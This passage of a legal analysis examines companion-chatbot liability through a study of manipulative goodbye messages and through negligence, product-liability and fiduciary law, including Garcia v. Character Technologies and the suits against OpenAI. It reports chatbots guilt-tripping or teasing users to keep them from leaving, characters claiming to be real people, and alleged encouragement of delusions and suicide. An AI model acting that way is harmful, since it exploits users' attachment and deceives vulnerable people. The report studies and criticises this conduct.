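| Wished the user well | 0.23 | 16 |
| Said it needed the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Complained that the user was leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demanded an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Described grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hinted that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

The paper's headline finding, that manipulative goodbyes increased engagement by up to 14 times, comes from the reply that hinted at one more thing. The needy reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", roughly quadrupled the number of messages, but from a very low base, and kept people chatting for only 26 seconds longer on average.

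Curiosity and anger explained much of why people kept talking, and enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. More than half of those who answered the needy reply did so politely.

Guilt had no measurable effect. The researchers had half expected this because participants had been using the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Guilt might matter more to someone like Ana after months of daily conversation, but the researchers did not test this or measure lasting harm or spending.

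In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed the same replies to other people in a brief exchange with a fictional app. The needy reply made readers more inclined to say they would stop using the app and that its maker should be liable. The hint about one more thing, which had kept people chatting longest, bothered readers no more than a neutral goodbye. Customers may therefore object to a crude plea but miss the tactic that works best, so a provider cannot take a lack of complaints as evidence that nothing is wrong.

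Flourish is useful evidence that a companion app can let people leave. Its different incentives as a public benefit corporation focused on wellness explain why competitors designed their apps differently, but hardly excuse them. The study leaves open whether the manipulative replies came from a developer's instructions, from training that rewarded engagement, or from behavior that emerged in the model without either. A provider can run the same test on its own product whatever the cause.

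### What a provider could have foreseen

A court decides whether a harm was foreseeable by asking what a reasonable company in the provider's position would have expected, which does not require evidence from a randomised trial. By the end of 2025, such a company would have expected some users to become attached despite knowing that the chatbot was software, and to be distressed if they lost it. It would also have known that a warmer persona made this more likely. Companion app providers had reason to expect the distress even earlier, after Replika users grieved over the 2023 update.

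Loneliness is harder to attribute to a companion chatbot. The trials do not show that these chatbots generally make people lonelier, and the short experiments found that they reduced loneliness. A claimant who says that an app isolated her would need evidence about her own life. If she was already lonely when she signed up, the provider will argue that her loneliness led her to the app.

Even a well-established effect of design may not help an individual claimant much. One extra case of dependence in every 23 people is about 4 in 100, but about 23 in 100 participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues showed signs of dependence, so most of them would probably have shown the same signs with a colder chatbot. A civil court usually asks whether the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused this person's harm, and on those figures alone the answer would be no.

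A legislature does not have to identify which users were affected. If the trial's results held for a service with a million users, an additional one in 23, or more than 40,000 people, would show signs of dependence. Lawmakers could reasonably regulate a design on that basis, particularly when the restricted feature does little for the user, as with needy goodbyes.

The experiments show that a needy message can keep people talking a little longer. None of them tested whether it sells lifetime plans, which is the most important gap for Ana because of the $300. Her provider could find out by comparing sales after needy and neutral goodbye messages, and its records may already contain the answer.

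## Negligence and the companion chatbot lawsuits

A company can foresee that its product will hurt someone and still owe that person no duty in negligence. American courts usually find a duty either because the defendant's own conduct created the risk, or because the defendant had a relationship with the claimant, or took on a task for her, that obliged it to protect her from dangers it did not create.

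### Creating a risk and owing protection

Lawyers often describe these routes using the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises the case law. A Restatement is not binding unless a court adopts it, and some state supreme courts have rejected this one's approach to duty.

Under section 7, as Stapleton (2009) explains, courts presume a duty when someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm, even if the claimant had no earlier connection with the defendant. Under section 37, people who have not created a risk generally have no duty to do anything about it, however easily they could help. If a shopper collapses in a store, the other customers have no legal duty to help her, but the store does, because the law treats a business and the customers on its premises as having a special relationship.

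Sections 38 to 44 list the exceptions to section 37, and most of them have at least a possible application to chatbots.

| Section | Where the duty comes from | A chatbot case it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | A statute that requires someone to protect another person | A state law on how chatbots must respond to a crisis |
| 39 | Earlier conduct, even blameless, that left a continuing risk of physical harm | An update that turns out to reinforce delusions |
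| 40 | A special relationship with the person in danger | A user in distress, if courts extended the list of relationships |
| 41 | A special relationship with someone who endangers others | A user who describes a planned attack |
| 42 | A protective service undertaken for the person in danger | A crisis-detection feature that the user relies on |
| 43 | A service undertaken for one person that protects another | Alerts to a parent about a child's conversations |
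| 44 | Taking charge of someone who appears endangered and helpless | Hard to apply, since a chatbot cannot take physical charge of anyone |

An opinion reproduced in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, part of a casebook for law students, lists a person's own actions, services voluntarily given, and special relationships as sources of duty. The court also calls duty "an exceedingly artificial concept", which suggests that judges have some freedom to extend it or refuse to.

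Most complaints about companion chatbots fall under the first route, since the provider's own product sent the messages. The second route matters when the danger comes from something other than the product. Suppose Ana tells her companion that she has had chest pains since the morning and doesn't want to bother her doctor. The company did not cause the pains. Whether it should have designed the chatbot to urge her to get help depends on whether it owes her protection. If the chatbot tells her to lie down and keep chatting, the first route applies, because the company's product has added to the danger.

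### Can a provider have a special relationship with its users?

Section 40 lists seven relationships: carriers and passengers, innkeepers and guests, businesses and people on their premises, employers and employees, schools and students, landlords and tenants, and custodians and the people in their custody. Courts can add others. Ana has none of these relationships with her provider, unless a court treats the app as the provider's premises.

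In 2018, the California Supreme Court considered what such relationships have in common, in a case where one student had stabbed another in a university laboratory. One party usually depends on the other for protection, and the other has enough control to provide it. The relationship covers a limited group rather than the public at large, and the party with the duty often benefits from it. Ana's provider makes money from a defined group of subscribers and controls everything the companion sends her. But she relies on it for company more than for safety, and it has no control over her home, her health or the people she meets.

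Another test is whether the claimant had lost the ability to look after herself. In *Bjerke v. Johnson*, the judges of the Minnesota Supreme Court disagreed about whether a farm owner had a special relationship with a girl whom another adult had abused on the farm. One judge who saw no special relationship reasoned that the girl still had normal opportunities to protect herself. Ana certainly has them, since she can close the app and phone a friend. A user's lawyers would have a stronger argument if her companion had spent months persuading her to distrust everyone else, but persuasion still restricts a person much less than custody does.

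A perceived relationship is therefore not, by itself, a special relationship under negligence law. Courts look for both real dependence by one party and real control by the other. Ana's feelings may help prove that she depended on the companion, but they do not give the company the kind of control that a school or hospital has.

An undertaking may be easier to show. Bittakis (2015) considers whether an electrician who carelessly breaches a contract also owes the customer a duty in negligence. Under section 42, much depends on whether the electrician knew that the work would reduce a risk of physical harm. Unlike safe wiring, conversation with a companion chatbot usually does not reduce such a risk, although a provider that advertised its chatbot as support for people in crisis would come closer to meeting this test.

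Specific safety features fit the rule better. Suppose a provider offers to alert parents when a child's conversations suggest danger, and a mother who has turned the alerts on stops checking the phone herself. If the alerts fail because the company was careless, she has a good argument that it took on a duty to protect her child. The older version of this rule, which the Minnesota Supreme Court quoted, applies whether the service is free or paid. Awkwardly, the rule places less responsibility on a provider that promises no protection than on one that tries to provide it.

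Section 39 best fits cases in which attachment grows slowly. A provider might launch a chatbot with no reason to expect trouble and discover a year later that some users have stopped sleeping. Although its earlier conduct was blameless, it would now have to take reasonable care to reduce the risk it had created. It could not avoid this duty by arguing that the users were already attached when it found out.

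### Careless conduct that causes only emotional harm

Ana has no physical injury, so she cannot rely on most of these rules. Section 47 of the Restatement allows claims for serious emotional harm alone when carelessness puts a person in immediate bodily danger, or when it occurs in certain categories of activity, undertaking or relationship in which carelessness is especially likely to cause such harm. The second situation covers the funeral-home cases and cases against telegraph companies that wrongly reported a death.

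States differ in how far they allow negligence claims for emotional distress. Florida normally requires some physical impact, but in 2002 its Supreme Court made an exception for a couple whose psychotherapist had revealed each spouse's confidences to the other. The usual rule made little sense there because confidentiality existed to prevent emotional injury.

A companion chatbot has some of the same features. The user confides in it and the provider sells closeness, so a careless provider is likely to hurt the user's feelings first. A perceived relationship fits this rule more naturally than any other in the Restatement.

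Courts recognise categories of relationship, and strong attachment has not been enough to create a new one. Most American courts refuse to compensate an owner for distress when someone carelessly kills a pet, even if the owner was more attached to it than to some relatives. A judge who turned away a grieving dog owner would need a reason to treat Ana better. Her lawyers could answer that the company, unlike a careless driver who kills a dog, sold her the companion, encouraged her attachment and provided a chatbot that she confided in for two hours a day. That answer is reasonable, but a court would have to extend the law to accept it.

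Ana would also need to prove serious harm, and disappointment with the new persona would not qualify. Months of disabling grief might, but the extra sadness at parting that Kirk and colleagues measured is probably well below what a court would call serious.

The $300 is even harder to recover in negligence, because American law recognises no general duty to avoid carelessly causing purely financial loss. To recover it, Ana will probably do better with a claim about the sale itself.

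### What Megan Garcia alleged

The leading court decision on companion chatbots, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), concerns a far graver case. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the order settled none of the facts.

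According to the complaint, the founders had developed an earlier chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it on safety and fairness grounds. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. The founders left in 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later. The app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over until August 2024.

Garcia blamed both the app's humanlike manner and particular conversations. Characters stuttered and made noises such as "Uhm", and the app showed a typing indicator before they replied. Many characters insisted they were real people. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. One asked him to stay faithful and avoid romantic interest in other women, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without her.

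He became withdrawn and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and attributed his problems to social media. He died in February 2024, moments after the character asked him to "come home" to her.

### Why Garcia's negligence claim survived

The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and therefore owed him no duty. Garcia disputed this and also argued that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk. In Florida, a defendant who owes no legal duty is not liable for another person's suicide, but can take on a duty by assuming custody and control of that person. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son. She relied instead on its control of the app, which she said targeted children.

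Judge Conway did not accept that substitute. She noted that Garcia had cited no authority for it, and she pointed to a decision that based a hospital's duty on the patient's confinement and the hospital's ability to supervise and restrain him.

Judge Conway then considered the other basis for a duty. Under the Florida Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.*, a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be able to control the risk. The complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers. Judge Conway reasoned that they had created a foreseeable risk they could control by releasing Character.AI to the public, so Garcia had alleged enough to establish a duty.

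The duty in *Garcia* thus rested on foreseeable risk, not on Sewell's relationship with the character or the company. *McCain* itself involved a man whose trenching machine hit an underground power cable, and the electricity company's duty did not depend on how he felt about it.

His attachment still mattered because it helped explain how the app could hurt him. The Google employees had warned that people tend to see a person behind the words, and Garcia alleged that the company had encouraged that tendency. On this reasoning, evidence about perceived relationships helps show that a risk was foreseeable, even though the relationship does not create the duty.

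Ana could use part of the same argument, because her provider also released a companion to the public, could foresee distress and controlled the design. But the Florida cases concern a duty to guard against injury, and *Garcia* arose from a death. Nothing in the order makes sadness or a bad purchase compensable. The order is also one trial judge's preliminary reading of Florida law, and other courts need not follow it.

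### The app as a product

Garcia also brought product liability claims. A claimant in strict liability has to show that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Garcia can therefore avoid some of the argument about duty, provided that the app is a product and not a service.

Courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products, so a reader harmed by imitating a character in a book usually cannot sue the publisher for selling a defective product. Software is harder to classify because it combines words with functional features. One Florida court held that Lyft's app was a product in a case where a person struck by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver. The claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed.

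Judge Conway drew the same line, holding that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages, giving users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programming the chatbots to use human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that even if the conversations were what ultimately harmed Sewell, the defects had made them possible.

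Law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction "completely nonsensical". He thinks nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design is part of the developer's expression. He would limit product liability to physical goods.

His objection is strongest for human mannerisms. A missing age check is clearly separate from anything a character says, but a stutter reaches the user as text. The distinction is still useful, because one can criticise a timer that prompts unsolicited messages without objecting to any particular message. Ana's lawyers could complain about a system that makes an emotional appeal whenever a user tries to leave. Their complaint would be weaker if they objected only to the sentence about being lonely.

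*Garcia* fits a wider pattern. According to Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), courts increasingly ask whether a particular feature works like a traditional product component or safety mechanism, rather than whether software in general is a product. Even companies that eventually win may have to disclose design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments before trial. That disclosure would be valuable to someone in Ana's position because it could show who or what was responsible for the sales message.

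### The other claims

Judge Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and did not allow her to amend it. Florida courts require extreme and outrageous conduct, which typically involves offensive physical contact, and every interaction took place through an electronic device. Even if the conduct had been outrageous, the company directed it at Sewell rather than his mother, who was not present. Because a chatbot cannot touch anyone, this claim will rarely succeed in Florida, even when the messages are cruel.

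The deceptive trade practices claim survived. Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real and that her son was too immature to understand that they weren't. Ana has always known that her companion is software, so she could not rely on that part of the order. She would need to identify another deception, perhaps the promise that she and the companion would never lose each other.

Garcia could also continue with a claim for unjust enrichment, which seeks the return of a benefit that the defendant cannot fairly keep. She pointed to the subscription fees and personal data that the company had received from Sewell. Ana would probably find it harder to recover her $300 this way, because a claimant in Florida normally cannot bring such a claim when a contract covers the same subject. Garcia disputed that there was a contract and disaffirmed any that her son had made as a minor, but Ana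 is 58 and agreed to the terms.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Judge Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She doubted that a human being makes an expressive choice when a language model selects the words, but she did not rule that the output was unprotected.

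She added in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so the Bill of Rights does not protect it. Goldman objects that nobody had argued otherwise, since Garcia had sued companies and not the chatbot. He is right, and because the defendants were companies, the footnote also made no difference to the duty of care.

### How the Character.AI family suits ended

Garcia's case ended without a jury trial. On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed on a settlement in principle, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court records. The court closed the case but left open the possibility of reviving it. On October 15, the plaintiffs dismissed it with prejudice, which means they cannot bring the same claims again. The settlement terms are not in the public court record.

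Other families had sued in the meantime. In December 2024, two parents sued in Texas on behalf of their children, alleging defective design, negligence and deceptive practices. Families filed three more federal complaints over two days in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). In one, from Colorado, the parents of a 13-year-old girl who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, its founders and Google.

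Most of these cases settled. Moen describes a "global settlement" between the defendants and numerous claimants, which a California probate court approved in July 2026. A referee approved the individual settlements on October 11, the day before Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy. Garcia's case and three other family suits, including those in Texas and Colorado, were then dismissed with prejudice.

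The families may well have received more, and sooner, from the settlements than they would have from a trial, but the settlements left the main legal questions open. No appeal court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning on duty, and nobody tested the allegations with evidence. Other judges can still find her order persuasive, but they have no verdict to consider alongside it.

### The suits against OpenAI

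Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT's design encouraged him to depend on it and that the company failed to protect him when he was in danger. ChatGPT was a general assistant that he first used for schoolwork, so the case tests whether a provider can owe a duty of care when it never advertised its product as a companion. Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, it could, because foreseeable risk does not depend on how a company describes its product.

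Many more suits followed. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, as Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents claimants, announced three suits in San Francisco against OpenAI for negligence. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, and together they also allege mental health harms.

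Adults have also sued over their own injuries. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a claim by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drew him further into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, and that OpenAI lacked safeguards that would have prevented this. His case is closer to Ana's because he is an adult, but he alleges physical self-harm and has a diagnosis. If he succeeds, a court will have accepted that the duty extends to adults, but Ana would still need to explain why it covers distress.

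Other claimants were never users. Families of people shot in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have sued OpenAI in California, according to Edelson (2026), the law firm that represents them. In a suit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). These cases concern what a provider owes to strangers whom a user might endanger, so they may depend on the rule in section 41 and be less relevant to attachment.

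Moen notes that, as of October 25, 2026, none of these lawsuits had led to a finding that a chatbot company was liable for a death or an injury. The allegations in *Raine* and the later cases remain unproven. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in San Francisco who are still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### The states' cases

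State attorneys general have instead relied largely on consumer-protection law. An individual who sues under Florida's statute must show a deceptive or unfair practice, causation and actual damages. A state can usually seek penalties or a court order to change the practice without proving that the practice caused a particular person's death. A state's case is therefore easier to prove, but it may bring no money to the people who were hurt.

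In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in these eight complaints. The states had coordinated the complaints through the same lawyers but filed them separately, so the same allegations could succeed in Iowa and fail in Idaho.

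The eight states' central allegation resembles the moral argument about cultivated reliance. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they contend that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust, including by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general accused the chatbot of "pretending to be their fake friend". OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders, and would keep improving them.

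Several states also began investigating Character.AI after Garcia's suit, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they identified potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. Kentucky has filed a complaint. In October, a coalition of 40 attorneys general cited the states' concerns in a notice to the bankruptcy court. The notice is not a lawsuit, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out. According to the notice, the company marketed its product as harmless entertainment despite knowing that it posed serious risks.

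No court had ruled on any of the state suits against OpenAI by October 25. Even a victory for the states would not establish that a provider owes each user a duty of care, because a company can violate a consumer-protection statute without owing one.

### Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide

A family that establishes a duty and a breach must still prove that the breach caused the death. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a provider can usually point to illness, family conflict or trouble at school. The family has to show that the person would probably have lived if the provider had taken reasonable care, but not that the chatbot was the only cause.

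Chat records are unusually detailed evidence of what the user and the chatbot wrote, but they cannot show what would have happened in a different conversation. In Sewell's case, a jury would have had to consider his diagnoses, his parents' decision to take away his phone five days before he died, and his mother's claim that the app caused his decline. It would also have had to interpret the character's last messages. Goldman writes that Sewell "arguably" took them as encouragement, but "come home" can also be an ordinary line in a romantic story.

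How hard it is to prove causation depends on which precaution the provider failed to take. If the complaint is that Character.AI should have kept a 14-year-old out, his family can argue that none of the conversations would have happened. The company would have to suggest that he might have lied about his age or found another app. If the complaint is that the characters were too affectionate, the family has to show how his life would have differed with a slightly colder chatbot, which nobody can know much about. Families therefore have a practical reason to emphasise age checks and crisis safeguards over the characters' warmth.

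In Florida, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the person did not read the warning provided or already knew the risk. Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known of its dangers, and Judge Conway found this sufficient at that stage. An adult who lives alone has no parent to act on a warning, so she would have to persuade a court that she would have acted on it herself, after using the app for months because she liked it.

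Developers often contend that clear information about a system's uses and risks should protect them from liability, a lawyer explains in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. That defense would be weak against Ana if the company had told her only that the companion is software. She already knew that, but she didn't know that the company would use it to sell her a lifetime plan or that its persona would disappear six months later.

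Even when the chatbot contributed to a suicide, the provider may argue that the user's own decision was the legal cause. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal link between a defendant's negligence and the death. They made exceptions where the defendant had custody of the person or had caused the mental illness that led to the suicide. Many courts now ask whether suicide was one of the risks that made the conduct negligent. This test is better for the families, since a company that needs safeguards against suicide will struggle to argue that a suicide was unforeseeable.

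OpenAI has used both kinds of argument in *Raine*. In its formal answer in November 2025, it attributed the death at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents' lawyers can reply that the repeated referrals show the system had detected the danger but continued the conversation. The records that OpenAI cites as evidence of its precautions may therefore also help the family to show that the company knew those precautions were failing.

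Courts have occasionally held people responsible for encouraging a suicide with words. In a Psychiatric Times discussion (2026), a psychiatrist recalled that a young woman in Massachusetts was convicted of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 after encouraging a friend to kill himself. Her case shows that a person's final decision does not always relieve someone else of responsibility. But she knew her friend and what he intended, whereas a chatbot provider may have had no employee who read the conversation. A family must therefore usually connect the death to the company's much earlier decisions about design and monitoring.

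Ana would find causation easier to prove than these families do, because only the company's change of model made her companion unrecognisable. The cause of her purchase is less certain. She would have to show that she bought the plan because of the message about losing each other, and a plain advertisement might have persuaded her too.

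## Fiduciary duty and whether a companion's maker owes loyalty

If Ana's provider were her fiduciary, she could ask for the $300 back without proving that the message about losing each other persuaded her to pay it. Fiduciaries must generally hand over any profit they make from their position, unless the other person gave informed consent. In 2025, the UK Supreme Court refused to let fiduciaries keep profits they would have earned anyway, as Lewis Silkin's *Supreme Court upholds strict fiduciary profit rule in Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025) explains, and left any major reform to Parliament.

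### What loyalty adds to care

Fiduciaries owe both care and loyalty, and loyalty is more demanding. Under a duty of care alone, Ana's provider could profit from her attachment as long as it took reasonable steps to protect her from harm. It could test several sales messages, drop the ones that distressed people, and keep the remaining one that sold the most lifetime plans. A duty of loyalty would forbid it from using her attachment to sell her anything unless she understood what it was doing and agreed.

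A fiduciary can charge for its work but cannot profit by exploiting its position. Trustees and lawyers charge fees, and a loyal provider could charge Ana the $20 a month she signed up for. In *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case from 1928, two men had shared the profits of a hotel lease, and the one who managed it quietly took a new lease for himself. An ordinary competitor could have done that, but Judge Cardozo held the manager to "something stricter than the morals of the market place", a phrase that the privacy scholar Daniel Solove quotes on TeachPrivacy.

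Many fiduciaries also owe a duty of confidentiality, which limits what they may do with information they receive in the relationship. A doctor may not usually repeat a patient's diagnosis, even though a stranger who overheard it on a bus usually could. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) explains that doctors, lawyers and accountants may not disclose a client's information against her interests or use it against her themselves. A company that never showed Ana's conversations to anyone could therefore still breach such a duty by using what she had said about her husband's death to time a sales pitch.

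Outsiders to a confidential relationship can also be liable. Solove describes a 1965 case from Ohio in which an insurance company faced liability for inducing a doctor to break a patient's confidence. If a companion's provider owed users confidentiality, an advertiser that knowingly paid it to misuse their confidences might face the same liability.

### When courts find a fiduciary outside the usual roles

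Trustees, lawyers and company directors are fiduciaries because of their roles. Courts can also decide that a relationship has become fiduciary because of how the parties dealt with each other. No court has recognized chatbot providers as fiduciaries by role, so Ana would have to rely on the facts of her own dealings with the company.

American courts are fairly open to such arguments. They weigh factors instead of consulting a fixed list, and Solove quotes the legal scholar Ethan Leib's view that the concept is flexible enough to cover new relationships of high trust in which one party is vulnerable. Leib has even argued that friends can be fiduciaries. (American courts also recognise confidential relationships, which matter mostly when someone wants to undo a gift or a contract.)

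Judges elsewhere insist more firmly on an undertaking, meaning that the supposed fiduciary must have agreed, in words or by conduct, to be loyal. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2009 that, without an undertaking, one party's power and the other's dependence are not enough to create a fiduciary relationship. Clover Alcolea discusses that decision and adds that in 2025 the High Court of Australia denied that vulnerability is the criterion for such a relationship.

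The most awkward precedent for Ana is the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025). Customers had bought cars on credit arranged by dealers, who received commission from the lenders. The customers argued that the dealers owed them loyalty. The court held that a fiduciary must have undertaken to act solely in the other person's interests. According to Cooley's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Commissions*, general trust and an expectation of advice do not satisfy that test.

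The judges reasoned that trust alone does not make someone a fiduciary, because otherwise a trusted sommelier would be one. According to One Essex Court, a barristers' chambers whose members acted for the winning lender, a car dealer did not become a fiduciary even by promising to recommend the best finance available. One of the three customers still recovered money, but under a consumer credit statute.

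The companion's apparent care for Ana is a vaguer promise than the car dealer's, and she always knew she was paying a business. Her lawyers could answer that a car buyer can see he is dealing with a salesman, whereas everything in her companion's manner suggested it was on her side. Mondaq's *Shifting Gears* quotes the court's description of its task as finding the boundary between normal self-interested dealing and cases where one party must "act altruistically in the interests of another". An English judge would probably put a subscription app on the commercial side of that boundary. Ana would have a better chance in an American state with a looser test, but she would be far from certain to win.

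### From information fiduciaries to AI companions

Legal scholars were applying fiduciary ideas to online services long before companion chatbots were widely used. In 2001, the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr suggested that some internet providers already had a fiduciary relationship with their users, and in 2004 Solove made a similar proposal about companies that collect personal data.

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, developed the idea of "information fiduciaries" ten years later. He observed that people have to trust online services with sensitive information, but that a company dealing with them at arm's length can use it against them unless its terms of service forbid this, and it can usually rewrite the terms. An information fiduciary would not have that freedom. He thought the duties should depend on a company's services and on "the kinds of dependence they produce and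 encourage in their end users", so he did not want to treat Facebook like a psychotherapist. The dependence criterion fits a companion app better than a search engine.

Balkin also had a constitutional purpose. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) argued that because a lawyer has no First Amendment right to reveal a client's secrets, the government might regulate what information fiduciaries do with personal data without violating their freedom of speech. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, who worked with him on the project, suggested persuading companies to accept the role voluntarily, and Balkin mentioned tax incentives and legal immunities as possible rewards. In *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, Balkin and Zittrain (2016) presented the idea to a wider audience, asking why Google and Facebook could use people's information for their own ends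 when doctors and lawyers could not.

The proposal attracted scholars and senators but never took hold in law. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, 2026) argues that this is because fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation by the person who is owed the duty, and vulnerability that comes from trust. Someone who hires a divorce lawyer hands over a particular problem, lets the lawyer handle much of it, and cannot easily judge the lawyer's work. Opening a Facebook account to look at a cousin's wedding photos involves none of this. Marks thinks that AI systems sold as advisers, therapists, agents and companions cultivate the features that social media platforms lacked.

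He places these systems on a spectrum, from those that companies deliberately market for a role fiduciaries have traditionally filled, such as a therapist, to those to which users attribute an authority the systems never claimed. To place a system on the spectrum, a court would look at its marketing and design, how it presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. Any loyalty the company owed would extend only to what the system had in practice undertaken to do, so the maker of a therapy chatbot would not take on every obligation of a licensed therapist.

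Ana's case is somewhere in the middle. Her provider deliberately sold her a companion, but companionship is not a service fiduciaries have traditionally provided. The case of the father who gradually came to confide in ChatGPT about his son's illness is closer to the far end, unless ChatGPT's own replies encouraged him to treat it as a confidant.

Those replies could matter a great deal, because Marks holds that a chatbot can create the duty through what it says and the trust it builds. The company that deployed the chatbot is then responsible. Suppose a companion tells a user that it will always put her interests first, though nobody at the company wrote or approved the sentence. On Marks's view, the company may have to keep that promise. Ana would therefore not need to find out whether an employee scripted her companion's expressions of devotion.

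Marks also argues that companies should not be able to disclaim these duties in standard terms of service, since they could otherwise cultivate the trust people place in a fiduciary without accepting the responsibility. Courts do let people consent to particular conflicts of interest, and they often let a contract shape what a fiduciary owes. But a clause Ana never read is poor evidence that she understood and accepted its terms. The argument is convincing as a recommendation about consumer contracts, but less so as a description of what every court already does.

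Marks believes that, without new legislation, courts could find that a companion's maker owes users a fiduciary duty, because they have long decided whether unfamiliar relationships are fiduciary by examining the facts. That is plausible in much of the United States, but in England *Hopcraft* leaves trial judges little room to recognize such a duty.

### Four duties above a threshold

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich, accepts that a fiduciary duty requires an undertaking and finds it in the product's design. He argues that an assistant built to express attentiveness, constancy and concern presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it. The strength of the undertaking depends on what the system is for, how much it encourages users to disclose about themselves, and how long the company expects people to keep using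 it.

Above a certain threshold, the company owes four duties:

- Loyalty: it must not put its own interests, or anyone else's, ahead of the user's.
- Care: it must make competent decisions and find out what it needs to know to make them.
- Good faith: it must use its control for purposes that fit the relationship the user entered.
- Candour: it must tell the user what she needs to know to protect herself, and keep doing so as things change.

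All four duties apply to every system above the threshold, but they demand more of a companion than of a productivity tool. The threshold is fairly low. Lange thinks a general assistant would ordinarily meet it if someone had used it for months, given it custom instructions and trusted it with personal details. On this account, makers would owe loyalty to many people who have never thought of themselves as having a companion. Marks seems more cautious about these users because he gives weight to whether the system ever claimed the role.

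Lange's duty of care is stricter than the duty in negligence. A company breaches it if it could detect a pattern of harm among its users but does not look for one, even if it could not have prevented the harm. Under negligence law, a company is liable for failing to look only if someone is harmed as a result.

The duty of loyalty Lange proposes does not depend on harm, because a company breaches it by making decisions under a conflict of interest. Lange therefore examines what companies measure when they train and adjust their systems. Measuring whether users benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is mainly a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty if the company knows the scores are misleading and keeps them because a better measure would reduce engagement. Measures of retention or revenue do create a conflict, since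 they tie decisions about the user to the company's own income.

A company must eliminate such a conflict if it can. Otherwise, it must neutralise the conflict, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the chatbot's behaviour, and by keeping records that an independent reviewer can check. If that fails too, the company must stop the conflicted activity.

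Taken strictly, this would put the makers of many commercial chatbots in breach before anyone had been hurt. A court would hesitate to go that far, and Lange does not ask it to. He offers the duties as standards for how companies organise themselves, not as remedies for individual users. They would still help someone like Ana indirectly, because a company that kept the records he describes would have documented why her companion talked about loneliness when she tried to leave.

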